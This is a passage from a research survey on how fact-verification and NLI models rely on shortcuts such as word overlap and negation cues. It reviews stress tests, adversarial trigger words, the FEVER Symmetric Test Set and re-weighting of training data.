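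The training data contained relatively few counterexamples to the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that fit the rule that a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words is entailed, and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of these counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

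Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised the accuracy of ESIM and BERT to 100% on the general pairs that are not entailments. Decomposable attention, which ignores word order, reached only 26%, as expected. The added examples used the same templates as the test, and BERT sometimes failed on templates left out of its training. Even so, the improvement suggests that the training data caused much of the original failure.

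### Swaps in FEVER claims

No published experiment seems to have swapped antonyms into FEVER claims and measured the effect on a FEVER-trained verifier. Liu and colleagues' survey lists attacks that substitute synonyms and broader or narrower terms, but none that substitutes an opposite. FEVER's own mutations include two kinds of substitution, neither of which called for an opposite. Some annotators used antonyms anyway, and Park and colleagues give four examples among 30 refuted claims, but nobody seems to have reported a verifier's accuracy on such claims separately.

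Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) ran the closest experiments on FEVER-trained models in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*. They took supported claims that mention two people and swapped the names. For example, "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name", which the evidence refutes. Of 69 such claims, a decomposable attention model got three right, ESIM two and a transformer none.

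These results fit the word-overlap shortcut, but some of the wrong answers may have been neutral. About 92% of the training pairs were neutral, because most retrieved sentences neither support nor refute a claim, and the published scores do not show how many of the wrong answers were neutral. There is less doubt about decomposable attention, which has to give the original and reversed claims the same answer because it ignores word order.

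Kim and colleagues also ran a test that came close to swapping "born" and "died". They inserted made-up birth and death dates into the evidence and generated claims such as "Emilia Clarke died in April". Half of the refuted claims gave the date of birth as the date of death, or the reverse. With the three labels equally common, all three models scored between 29% and 31%, no better than guessing. After training on similar examples, ESIM reached 97% and the transformer 99%. About 4% of FEVER's claims contain "born" or "died", so ordinary training included both words but did not teach the models to match each one to the right date. The scores cover every type of claim in the test, not just those with reversed dates.

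### Controlled edits to meaning graphs

More recent work covers language models and a wider range of edits, but still not antonyms. In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) edited claims using Abstract Meaning Representation, which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph of concepts and relations. GPT-4o converted each claim into a graph, changed one aspect of the graph and turned the result back into a sentence. To add a negation, for example, it inserted a marker of negative polarity.

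GPT-4o also checked whether the new claim agreed with or contradicted the original, as intended. Human annotators agreed with the resulting label for 23 of 24 claims whose label was meant to stay the same, but for only 13 of 33 whose label was meant to reverse. Dhole and colleagues therefore corrected by hand a separate test set of 200 edited claims, based on 20 claims from the second FEVER competition. This set uses only the SUPPORTS and REFUTES labels.

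The table shows accuracy on this set. The last two columns are for GPT-4o-mini after further training, either on claims from the competition or on those claims plus edited versions.

| Edit | Label | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Trained on FEVER 2.0 | Trained on edits too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a topic | Same | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Add a source | Same | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Add a related event | Same | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
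| Restructure the sentence | Same | 95% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Hedge | Same | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Shift the focus | Same | 90% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Reverse with an adverb | Reversed | 53% | 68% | 68% | 79% |
| Add a negation | Reversed | 65% | 65% | 82% | 94% |
| Remove a negation | Reversed | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Add a word such as "hardly" | Reversed | 60% | 70% | 55% | 80% |
| Hedge | Reversed | 50% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

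Both untrained models did worse on every edit that reversed the label than on any edit that preserved it. The edits using "hardly" or "barely" are the closest to an antonym, because they reverse a claim without "not". After training on the competition's claims, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate on added negations but less accurate on words like "hardly", where its accuracy fell from 70% to 55%. That edit had 20 claims, so the drop amounts to three claims, too few to show that the training did harm. Only three claims tested the removal of a negation.

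Some of the labels are also questionable. One hedged claim in the paper is that the public doubts Andrew Kevin Walker was born in 1864, and its intended label is the opposite of the original claim's. But evidence about Walker's date of birth does not show what the public doubts, so under FEVER's definitions the correct label would be NOT ENOUGH INFO.

Dhole and colleagues also replaced named entities with others of the same category, which resembles swapping mutually exclusive terms. Seven models scored between 41% and 59% on FEVER claims that were automatically edited with the aim of reversing their label, around the 50% expected from guessing. These claims did not go through the manual correction, and annotators had rejected most of the reversed labels they checked, so many of the apparent errors may have been correct answers.

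## Experiments that add words without changing the correct verdict

Antonym swaps test whether a verifier responds to a change in meaning. Other experiments add words that don't affect the correct verdict and count how often the verifier's verdict changes. If the added words include a cue such as "not" but give no information about the claim, a verifier that compares the claim with the evidence should not change its verdict.

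One way to do this is to add a tautology, which leaves the correct label unchanged, whichever of the three verdicts it is.

### Two tautologies in natural language inference

Naik and colleagues added tautologies to every example in MultiNLI's development set. They had previously read 100 model errors and attributed 29 to word overlap and 13 to strong negation words. In one of the negation errors, the premise says that enthusiasm for a Broadway show is dwindling, and the hypothesis says that audiences no longer attend the show enthusiastically. The hypothesis follows from the premise, but the model predicted contradiction.

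Their negation test appends "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. A model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction should then be more likely to predict that label. Their word-overlap test appends "and true is true", which contains no negation but makes the hypothesis less similar to the premise. In the Bullitt claim, seven of the eight words also occur in the evidence (88%). Adding "and true is true" lowers the share to nine of twelve (75%), and a model that relies on word overlap may then stop predicting entailment. The negation test's phrase lowers the share even more, to nine of thirteen (69%).

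The table shows the accuracy of the six models from the antonym test on the genres that also occur in the training data.

| Model | Original | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked recurrent encoder | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Simple recurrent baseline | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% |
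| Bag-of-words baseline | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% |

On average, the models lost 23 points with the negation phrase and 17 points with the phrase without negation. The difference of about 6 points may be due to "not", but it could also come from the extra length or the word "false".

Naik and colleagues also found that the models wrongly predicted neutral more often, with no increase in wrong predictions of contradiction. Those would have increased if the models had taken "not" as a sign of contradiction. Adding "and true is true" also shifted errors towards neutral, which rose from 33–39% of all errors to 74–86% for five of the six models. Naik and colleagues conclude that the loss of word overlap mattered more than the negation.

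Word overlap may not be the full explanation either. In a third test, Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" five times to the premise, which removes none of the words the two sentences shared. Accuracy still fell by an average of 18 points. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) includes a classifier with handcrafted features for word overlap and negation words, which ought to suffer most from these tests. Its accuracy did not fall much, and the paper suggests that the added phrases may affect models in other ways. For example, the phrases may be unlike anything in the training data.

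Transformers made similar errors. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports accuracy of around 60% when "and true is true" is added, roughly 20 points below the ordinary development set. On the negation test, 93% of BERT's errors and 91% of XLNet's were entailments labelled neutral. The paper calls these models fragile to strong negation words, but if they had used negation as a cue, they should have predicted contradiction rather than neutral.

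People can cope with the odd phrasing. Annotators' labels matched the original labels for 91% of the examples with "and true is true", a rate that Naik and colleagues describe as similar to the agreement on MultiNLI. They give no agreement figure for the negation phrase.

Retraining can fix the failure without teaching a model to ignore tautologies in general. Naik and colleagues added a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" attached. The simple recurrent baseline then scored 68.9% on the negation test, up from 51.4%, but only 49.0% when the phrase was "and green is not red". Both phrases contain "not", and the added training examples included that word under all three labels, so the model seems to have learned to ignore one particular phrase. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which training on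 some of the test examples greatly improved accuracy on both tests, but Naik and colleagues' result makes that improvement harder to interpret.

The negation test also covers only one negation word. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) extends it with other words associated with contradiction.

### Tautologies in FEVER claims

*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) includes the same kind of edit to FEVER claims in a benchmark with 16 types of small change. The edit appends "and true is true" three times, which adds no negation cue. Mamta and Cocarascu tested a BERT model trained on FEVER and three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They prompted the language models with instructions alone, with six worked examples, or with a request to think step by step.

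The attack success rate is the percentage of edited claims that fool the model. For BERT, the published rates match the relative fall in accuracy. Adding the tautology lowered its accuracy from 94.01% to 80.26%, and (94.01 − 80.26) / 94.01 is 14.6%. This calculation undercounts changed verdicts, because a verdict that changes from wrong to right cancels out one that changes from right to wrong.

On its own, 14.6% suggests that the tautology disturbs BERT considerably. But contractions, such as "didn't" for "did not", have a rate of 13.5%:

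| Model | Original accuracy | Success rate, contractions | Success rate, tautology |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on FEVER | 94.0% | 13.5% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, instructions only | 57.4% | 17.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, worked examples | 66.6% | 4.6% | 38.2% |
| Mistral 7B, instructions only | 72.7% | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B, worked examples | 83.8% | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| Mistral 7B, step by step | 81.1% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
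| Gemma 7B, instructions only | 77.4% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 7B, step by step | 72.1% | 7.2% | 8.8% |

The table leaves out Gemma with worked examples because its published success rates do not fit its accuracies.

BERT has similar rates, between 13.0% and 13.7%, for five other minor edits: expanding contractions, writing numbers as words, replacing adjectives with synonyms, repeating a word and breaking subject-verb agreement. Many claims contain no number or contraction to change, so these edits are unlikely to have such similar effects by themselves. Something common to all the edited sets may have lowered accuracy. One possibility is extra spaces around punctuation, which appear in one of the edited claims that Mamta and Cocarascu print. Whatever the cause, only about 1 point of BERT's 14.6% is specific to the tautology.

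When Llama was given worked examples, however, the tautology's success rate was 34 points higher than that of contractions, and accuracy fell to 41.2%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Mamta and Cocarascu suggest that the tautology interferes with the pattern the model picked up from the examples. Unlike the Mistral and Gemma models, this version of Llama was not trained to follow instructions, so it may depend more on that pattern. Since the tautology contains no cue for any verdict, the result shows fragility but not claim-only bias.

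The wrong baseline can also make a remedy look harmful. Mamta and Cocarascu added six original claims and their edited versions to Mistral's prompt, and the tautology's success rate rose from 7.3% to 11.1%. But the longer prompt also lowered accuracy on unedited claims from 83.8% to 77.4%, and the 11.1% is calculated against the old 83.8%. With the new prompt, the tautology lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 6.3 points before, so the model had become less sensitive to it despite being less accurate overall.

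### Choosing a neutral edit

To measure the effect of a cue, a tester has to compare it with a similar edit that lacks the cue:

effect of the cue = share of verdicts changed by the cue edit − share changed by the neutral edit

The neutral edit should have the same length, position and style as the edit that adds the cue. "And false is indeed false" would be a closer match for "and false is not true" than "and true is true" is, because it also has five words, includes "false" and is just as odd. Contractions are a weaker control for a tautology because they add no words, so they show how much accuracy falls after almost any edit, but not how much it falls after a long, strange addition.

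*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) describes a test with a built-in control for models that fill in a missing word. The first sentence says that a person likes, or doesn't like, an activity, and the second says that the person is, or isn't, happy to do an activity that the model has to name. Repeating the first activity makes sense if both sentences are affirmative or both are negative, but not if only one is negative. The four versions differ only in their negations, so researchers can attribute a drop in repetition to negation.

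Randomly drawn words are not neutral if the tester keeps the ones that most reduce the model's accuracy. In a sentiment-analysis experiment, Arockiaraj and colleagues drew words at random but selected among them by their effect on the model. The resulting phrase, "pointless sooooo lifeless", reduced accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to 11%.

### Single words that change a verdict

Researchers can search for the words that most change a model's predictions instead of choosing a cue in advance. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) did this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* for models trained on SNLI, placing one word before each hypothesis. Adding "nobody" reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailments from 89.5% to 0.03% and caused the decomposable attention model to label 99.4% of entailments as contradictions.

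Most of the words that the search found had ranked high by pointwise mutual information. Wallace and colleagues also tested three words that this measure had linked to contradiction, "no", "tv" and "naked". Adding any one of them reduced the decomposable attention model's accuracy on entailments to below 4%. "Tv" and "naked" don't negate anything, so their results are better evidence of a learned cue than the result for "nobody". The evidence is still imperfect because a hypothesis that mentions a television missing from the premise may no longer be entailed.

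Accuracy on contradictions fell much less. The most effective words lowered it by an average of 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the sentences share many words, and a fixed word cannot increase the overlap for every example.

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, repeated the search on FEVER. Their verifier was a RoBERTa model with oracle evidence for SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims. The table lists the three most effective words for each change of verdict, with the verifier's F1 score on the original claims and after adding each word. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.)

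| Original verdict | Intended verdict | F1 before | Words, with F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | REFUTES | 0.938 | only (0.014), nothing (0.017), nobody (0.036) |
| SUPPORTS | NOT ENOUGH INFO | 0.938 | neither (0.047), none (0.071), Neither (0.155) |
| REFUTES | SUPPORTS | 0.846 | some (0.687), Sometimes (0.724), Some (0.743) |
| REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO | 0.846 | recommended (0.658), Recommend (0.686), Supported (0.710) |
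| NOT ENOUGH INFO | REFUTES | 0.817 | Only (0.624), nothing (0.638), nobody (0.678) |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | SUPPORTS | 0.817 | nothing (0.638), existed (0.800), area (0.808) |

For REFUTES, the words partly match the phrases found by counting. "Only" resembles "only ever" in Schuster and colleagues' list and "is only" in the FaVIQ paper's list. "Nothing" and "nobody" are in neither list, although they are negative, like most of the listed phrases. For SUPPORTS, "some" is close in meaning to "at least one", but "existed" and "area" have no counterpart among the top ten bigrams. None of the words for NOT ENOUGH INFO matches a top-ranked bigram for that verdict.

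The table lists "nothing" as a way to turn NOT ENOUGH INFO claims into both REFUTES and SUPPORTS, with the same score of 0.638 for each. The score reflects how many claims the verifier got wrong, so it doesn't show which wrong verdicts the verifier gave.

It was much easier to make the verifier reject a supported claim than accept a refuted one. Averaged over the ten most effective words, F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.060 when the attack aimed to turn SUPPORTS into REFUTES, but only from 0.846 to 0.749 when it aimed to turn REFUTES into SUPPORTS. Adding one of these words would therefore do little to help someone get a false claim accepted.

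### When the added word changes the meaning

Many of these words change the correct label or make it unclear. "Only Bullitt is a movie directed by Peter Yates" adds a claim about every other film, which the evidence does not support. "Nobody Bullitt is a movie directed by Peter Yates" is not a grammatical sentence, so it has no clear label. Atanasova and colleagues treat a supported claim with "none" in front of it as refuted. If that is right, the verifier's new verdict is correct.

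Eight of the 18 words in the table are negation words. Atanasova and colleagues measured how similar each claim remained to the original, but did not count how often the words reversed its meaning. On a scale with a nominal maximum of 5, supported claims scored 5.13 before the edit and 4.27 with the words meant to produce REFUTES, the largest drop for any change of verdict. The researchers suspect that the most effective words work partly by reversing the claim's meaning.

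Requiring the added words to keep claims similar to the originals removed most of the effect. For words chosen to turn SUPPORTS into REFUTES, average F1 was 0.702 with this requirement and 0.060 without it. The requirement was imperfect, since the top word for that change was "never", which lowered F1 to 0.048. But the list also includes words with no obvious link to any verdict, such as "investors", which reduced F1 on supported claims from 0.938 to 0.696. It is unclear how much of this drop any added word would cause, because there is no comparison with words that were not selected for their effect.

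Atanasova and colleagues also had the language model GPT-2 write complete claims that included the cue words. It wrote two sets of 156 claims, with 52 in each set intended for each verdict. Annotators assigned NOT ENOUGH INFO to 85 claims in one set and 61 in the other, and REFUTES to 32 and 28. The intended label was often wrong even though GPT-2 had written fluent sentences around the cue words.

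Judged by the annotators' labels, the verifier still did badly, with F1 scores of 0.534 and 0.635 compared with 0.866 on the original claims. But reliance on the cue does not explain every error. In one example, the claim was that Kamala Harris "did not defeat Sanchez", and the evidence showed that she did. A verifier that relied on "did not" should have chosen the correct verdict, REFUTES, but this one got it wrong.

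### Rewritten claims that lose the original falsehood

The same problem affects attacks that rewrite the whole claim. *AtomEval* splits each fact in the original and rewritten claims into a subject, a relation, an object and any modifier, then compares them. In one example, the original claim gives the date of the film *Reign Over Me* as 2010, but the evidence gives 2007. One rewrite changes the date to 2007, so a verifier is correct to stop refuting that part of the claim.

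For *AtomEval*, annotators inspected 420 rewrites of refuted FEVER claims and judged 217 invalid. Apart from copying details from the evidence, the most common faults were distorting the central fact (72 rewrites) and drifting to unrelated topics (58). In one case of drift, the rewrite turned a claim about the painter Bob Ross into a story about a CIA operative.

The paper also reports the results of an automatic check on attacks against a verifier built on Llama 3 8B. Across five methods of attack and three language models that wrote the claims, an average of 25.3% of rewrites changed the verdict, but only 16.6% did so and passed the check. About a third of the apparent successes were therefore invalid. The method closest to adding words surrounds the false claim with distracting context:

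| Model that wrote the claims | Verdict changed | Verdict changed and rewrite valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.8% | 13.1% |

The check rejected between a sixth and a quarter of the successes from adding context, so this method corrupted fewer claims than some others did. For example, when Mistral-7B instead disguised claims with indirect wording, the check lowered the success rate from 51.8% to 24.0%.

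The check found only 61% of the contradictions that annotators had identified. Its results for omitting information also look very different from the extreme case described earlier, in which almost no rewrites that weakened or dropped details preserved the falsehood. Here, 55.5% of Qwen2.5-32B's rewrites by omission changed the verdict, and 52.0% also passed the check. These percentages are therefore rough estimates of how many attacks are genuine.

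### Separating the cue from a failure to notice it

In the negation experiments, a verifier's answer may not show whether it processed the "not" correctly, ignored it or treated it as a sign of REFUTES. Adding a tautology removes this ambiguity because the correct label does not change. The table shows what would happen to a SUPPORTS claim, assuming the added phrase leaves enough word overlap.

| How the verifier decides | Negate the claim | Add "and false is not true" | Add "and false is indeed false" |
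|---|---|---|---|
| Compares claim and evidence | REFUTES, right | SUPPORTS, right | SUPPORTS, right |
| Treats "not" as a sign of REFUTES | REFUTES, right | REFUTES, wrong | SUPPORTS, right |
| Relies on word overlap | SUPPORTS, wrong | SUPPORTS, right | SUPPORTS, right |

If the verdict changes to REFUTES with the negation phrase but not with the neutral one, the cue caused the change. This is direct evidence of how a word affects a verifier, which word counts and claim-only classifiers cannot provide. The test also works on NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which keep their label when negated.

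A verifier that ignores "not" altogether would also pass the test, so passing does not show that a verifier understands negation. FEVER still seems to lack the decisive comparison, which requires adding a negation without changing the claim's meaning. Mamta and Cocarascu's tautology contains no negation, and the most effective words that Atanasova and colleagues found often change the claim's meaning.

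## Test sets in which the claim alone cannot give the answer

Researchers can change the evidence instead of adding a cue to the claim, so that the same claim is supported in one test item and refuted in another. A verifier that decides from the claim's wording alone then gets one of the two wrong.

### The Symmetric Test Set

Schuster and colleagues built such a test from FEVER pairs, each consisting of a claim and one evidence sentence. For every original pair, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that have the same label but concern a contrary fact. The new evidence also had to reverse the label of the original claim, and the original evidence had to reverse the label of the new claim. Crossing the sentences therefore gives two more pairs, as in this published example, with the evidence paraphrased:

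| Pair | Evidence | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | He spent 13 seasons as the Lakers' point guard. | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | REFUTES |
| New | The Giants were the only team he played for. | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | REFUTES |
| Cross | The Giants were the only team he played for. | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | SUPPORTS |
| Cross | He spent 13 seasons as the Lakers' point guard. | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | SUPPORTS |

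"Did not" goes with REFUTES in the training data, but here it occurs once under each label.

Schuster and colleagues started from 99 SUPPORTS pairs and 140 REFUTES pairs. Each became four pairs in the full set, for a total of 956. They left out NOT ENOUGH INFO because such pairs are easy to produce. Two people labelled a random sample of 285 pairs, choosing among all three verdicts, and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time.

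Some published examples suggest where the other 6% may come from. One original claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the evidence places him in a street gang with roots in Los Angeles. The new claim is that Williams moved from Cuba to California at the age of 15. In the cross pair, the gang sentence is labeled as supporting this new claim, although it mentions neither Cuba nor his age. In another example, a sentence calling Tim Roth an English actor is labeled as refuting the claim that he is an American actor. Under FEVER's guidelines, both pairs would be labeled NOT ENOUGH INFO.

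### Why a claim-only rule scores exactly 50%

The set contains 478 claims, each in two claim-evidence pairs, one labelled SUPPORTS and the other REFUTES. A rule that uses only the claim must return the same verdict for both pairs. If it never answers NOT ENOUGH INFO, it gets one pair right per claim, so its accuracy is exactly 50% (478 of 956). If it sometimes gives that answer, it scores lower. This holds however the rule works, whether it relies on cue words or world knowledge.

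The same argument applies to a rule that uses only the evidence, since each evidence sentence also occurs once under each label. Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, relied on this property to use 316 claims from the set as a negative control. Their classifier received no evidence and reached a ROC-AUC of 50.7%, indistinguishable from chance.

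A verifier that uses both sentences without comparing them can do somewhat better. Suppose it gives the claim a score f(c) and the evidence a score g(e), and answers SUPPORTS if the sum exceeds some threshold. To get all four pairs right in the Magic Johnson example, it would need sums above the threshold for both cross pairs and below it for the other two. But the two cross pairs contain the same four sentences as the other two pairs, so the two sums in each group add up to the same total, and the verifier cannot meet both conditions. It can therefore get at most three of the four right, or 75%.

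The design does not rule out the word-overlap shortcut. In the Tim Roth example, the claims and the evidence sentences differ only in whether they say "English" or "American", and the label is SUPPORTS whenever the nationalities match. A verifier that counted shared words precisely enough would get all four pairs right. It would get only two right in the Magic Johnson example, where one of the claims contains a negation.

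### Which pairs the published scores cover

Schuster and colleagues took three verifiers trained on FEVER and compared their accuracy on the SUPPORTS and REFUTES pairs of the development set with their accuracy on the new test set.

| Verifier | FEVER development set | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 points |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 points |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 points |

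The paper's introduction gives 58.7% as NSMN's accuracy on the Symmetric Test Set, but according to the caption to the results, the scores are for the generated pairs. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, list the BERT score with a sample size of 717, or three new pairs for each of the 239 originals, so the scores leave out the original pairs.

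Without the original pairs, the 50% guarantee no longer holds. Each original claim now occurs only once, with the opposite of its original label, while each new claim still occurs under both labels. Let p be the share of original pairs that a claim-only rule labels correctly. For each original, the rule gets one of the new claim's two pairs right, and it gets the remaining pair right only if it was wrong about the original. Its expected accuracy on the generated pairs is

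(1 + (1 − p)) / 3 = (2 − p) / 3

This ranges from 2/3 for a rule that is always wrong about the originals to 1/3 for one that is always right. The researchers chose only originals that NSMN labelled correctly, so p is 1 for NSMN. If NSMN had decided entirely from the claims, it would have scored 33.3%, not 50%. It scored 58.7%, so it must have used the evidence for many of the pairs.

The error count also limits how often NSMN could have ignored the evidence. A model that used only the claims would get two of the three generated pairs wrong for each original. NSMN made about 296 errors, so it could have used only the claims on every pair for at most 148 of the 239 originals, or 62%. The true number is probably lower, because some of the errors must have had other causes.

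A much weaker model comes close to the claim-only prediction. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that the small model TinyBERT scored 69.4% on FEVER's development set and 43.1% on the symmetric test. With p = 0.694, the formula gives 43.5%. This agreement could be a coincidence, but a model that relies mostly on the claim would be expected to score below 50%.

The choice of pairs also makes later results hard to compare. A second release of the data, which includes original pairs, has 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing. Schmaltz and Beam's model scored 60.8% on the 717 generated pairs and 70.8% on the newer test split. They attribute the higher score to the original pairs. Including the 239 original pairs would similarly raise NSMN's accuracy from 58.7% to 69.0%.

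### Selected originals and invented evidence

Choosing originals that NSMN classified correctly may have exaggerated its drop. Claims with a helpful cue were more likely to be selected than claims with a misleading one, and the helpful cues became misleading when the researchers gave those claims the opposite label. Schuster and colleagues explain that they wanted to measure the drop on the new pairs, which would be harder if NSMN had already misclassified the originals. ESIM and BERT were not used in the selection, and their performance fell slightly more than NSMN's. But they were trained on the same claims, so they may have learned the same cues, which would have helped them on the same originals.

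The invented evidence often contradicts facts that a pretrained model may have learned from Wikipedia, as a sentence naming Phillip D'Antoni as the director of *Bullitt* would. An error may therefore come from a stored fact rather than from a cue in the claim.

Schmaltz and Beam separated the generated pairs by whether the evidence was real or invented. Their BERT-based model was right 81.6% of the time when a new claim was paired with the original evidence, but only 50.4% of the time when the evidence was invented, which they describe as essentially no better than chance. They suggest that invented evidence is difficult because it can turn one kind of thing into another, such as a television show into a music album. Real updates to Wikipedia more often concern a new job or achievement. Editing a sentence in isolation may also produce unusual wording.

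They found some support for this explanation in the distances between the model's internal representations of the claim and the evidence, which are smaller when the two match well. When the model answered only if these distances were below the averages for correct predictions in training, its accuracy on pairs with invented evidence rose to 66.2%, but it answered fewer than half of those pairs.

Even at 50.4%, the model must have changed many of its verdicts in response to the invented evidence. It was right on 92.6% of ordinary development pairs. Assuming it was equally accurate on the originals, it would have been right on only about 13% of the pairs with invented evidence if it had kept the same verdict for each claim.

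Stored facts also probably don't explain most of the drop in ESIM's accuracy. Its only pretrained component was its GloVe word vectors, which contain far less factual knowledge than BERT, yet it lost 24.9 points, nearly as much as BERT's 27.9. The strange wording of some invented evidence could have affected both models.

### The same method in argument comprehension

Shortly before the FEVER test, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) balanced a dataset in which "not" was a cue. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, called warrants. The model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong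 one is that they all do.

In 64% of items, "not" occurred in only one of the two warrants, and the warrant containing it was correct in 61% of those items. BERT's best run reached 77% accuracy, three points below the average for untrained people. But a version given only the warrants, without the rest of the argument, reached 71% in its best run.

The dataset was easy to balance because each wrong warrant, combined with the reason, implies the opposite of the claim, so it becomes the correct answer if the claim is negated. For example, if all search engines redirect to Google, people can't really choose to avoid it, which supports the negated claim that Google is a harmful monopoly. Niven and Kao added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer reversed. Each pair of warrants then occurred twice with opposite answers, so a rule that used only the warrants could score no more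 than 50%.

BERT's best run fell from 77% to 53% on the balanced test, where its average was 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that cues accounted for all of its earlier success. The balanced test is stronger evidence for this than the warrant-only model's accuracy, which shows only that the cues were available.

The word "not" was only a small part of the problem, because the warrant containing it was correct just 52% of the time on the original test set. Choosing that warrant where possible and guessing otherwise would have scored about 51.5%, so BERT must have used other cues too. Balancing removed all the cues without anyone having to identify them, which is an advantage over deleting words from a list.

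The FEVER verifiers did not fail as completely as BERT. They scored well above a claim-only rule, while BERT scored at chance on the balanced arguments. The argument task had only 1,210 training items and required knowledge that the items did not supply, so BERT had less opportunity to learn the intended task.

### Re-weighting the training data as a test of cause

The drops on the generated pairs could come from cues in the claims, but also from word overlap or the invented evidence. To test the cues directly, Schuster and colleagues changed how much each training example counted, so that phrases no longer predicted a verdict. They gave example i a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is positive, and measured how strongly a phrase w was associated with a label l:

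b(w, l) = total weight of examples with w in the claim and label l / total weight of examples with w in the claim

They then chose the weights that minimised

Σ_w max_l b(w, l) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels, and the second penalizes large weights. During training, the loss on each example was multiplied by that example's weight.

Of the claims containing "did not", 83% are labelled REFUTES, 11% SUPPORTS and 6% NOT ENOUGH INFO. To balance this phrase alone, each SUPPORTS claim containing it would have to count about 7.5 times as much as a REFUTES claim, and each NOT ENOUGH INFO claim about 14 times as much. The actual weights also had to balance every other phrase. They lowered the REFUTES share of "did not" to 35% and that of the other nine top-ranked phrases to between 30% and 35%.

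The table gives accuracy after re-weighting and the change, in points, from ordinary training.

| Verifier | Generated pairs | Change | FEVER development set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 59.3% | +3.4 | 76.0% | −4.8 |
| BERT | 61.6% | +3.3 | 84.6% | −1.6 |

The training examples and the models were the same, so the gains are evidence that the phrases caused some of the errors. A drop in performance on FEVER would also make sense, because the same cues occur in its development set and help the models there.

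However, BERT's 1.6-point loss may have been an accident of a single training run. In notes released with the data, Schuster, Shah and colleagues report averages over five runs. Re-weighting raised BERT's accuracy on the generated pairs from 57.5% to 61.6%, while its accuracy on FEVER hardly changed, from 85.9% to 86.0%. The gain on the generated pairs is more than four times its standard error across runs, but every run used the same 717 pairs. If re-weighting does not in fact reduce accuracy on FEVER, BERT could answer most of the ordinary claims without depending on these phrases.

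Re-weighting recovered only a small share of the lost accuracy. BERT regained 3.3 of the 27.9 points it lost in the first experiment, or 12%, and about 15% of the loss in the repeated one. ESIM regained 14%. If the phrases had caused the whole drop and re-weighting had fully removed their influence, accuracy on the generated pairs would have risen much closer to accuracy on FEVER.

The remaining 85% or more may still have something to do with the claim. The method balances phrases one at a time, but a model can also use combinations of words, sentence structure or topic, and BERT's claim-only accuracy was already higher than the top-ranked bigrams could explain. Retraining the claim-only classifier with the new weights would show whether its accuracy falls to chance, but Schuster and colleagues report no such experiment.

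Other causes of error would remain even if the claims contained no signal. Re-weighting was not designed to remove the word-overlap shortcut, since the weights depend only on the words in the claims, not on how many of those words also appear in the evidence. It also doesn't address any difficulty with invented evidence, and wrong labels could account for a few points. The experiment therefore shows that cue phrases have a causal effect, but the size of the recovery is not a good estimate of the amount of claim-only bias.

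### VitaminC and real changes to Wikipedia

Real evidence can reverse a verdict when the facts change. "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was correct until July 2019, when Simona Halep won the tournament. The phrase "failed to" is a strong cue for REFUTES, but whether the claim is supported depends only on the date of the evidence.

In *Get Your Vitamin C!*, Schuster and colleagues used such changes to build a much larger dataset. Annotators examined 304,671 revised Wikipedia sentences and found that about 35% of the revisions changed a fact. For each of these, they wrote two claims where possible, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. One edit, for example, raised the number of German coronavirus cases from 349 to 444. The new sentence supported the claim that there had been more than 400 cases, and the old sentence refuted it.

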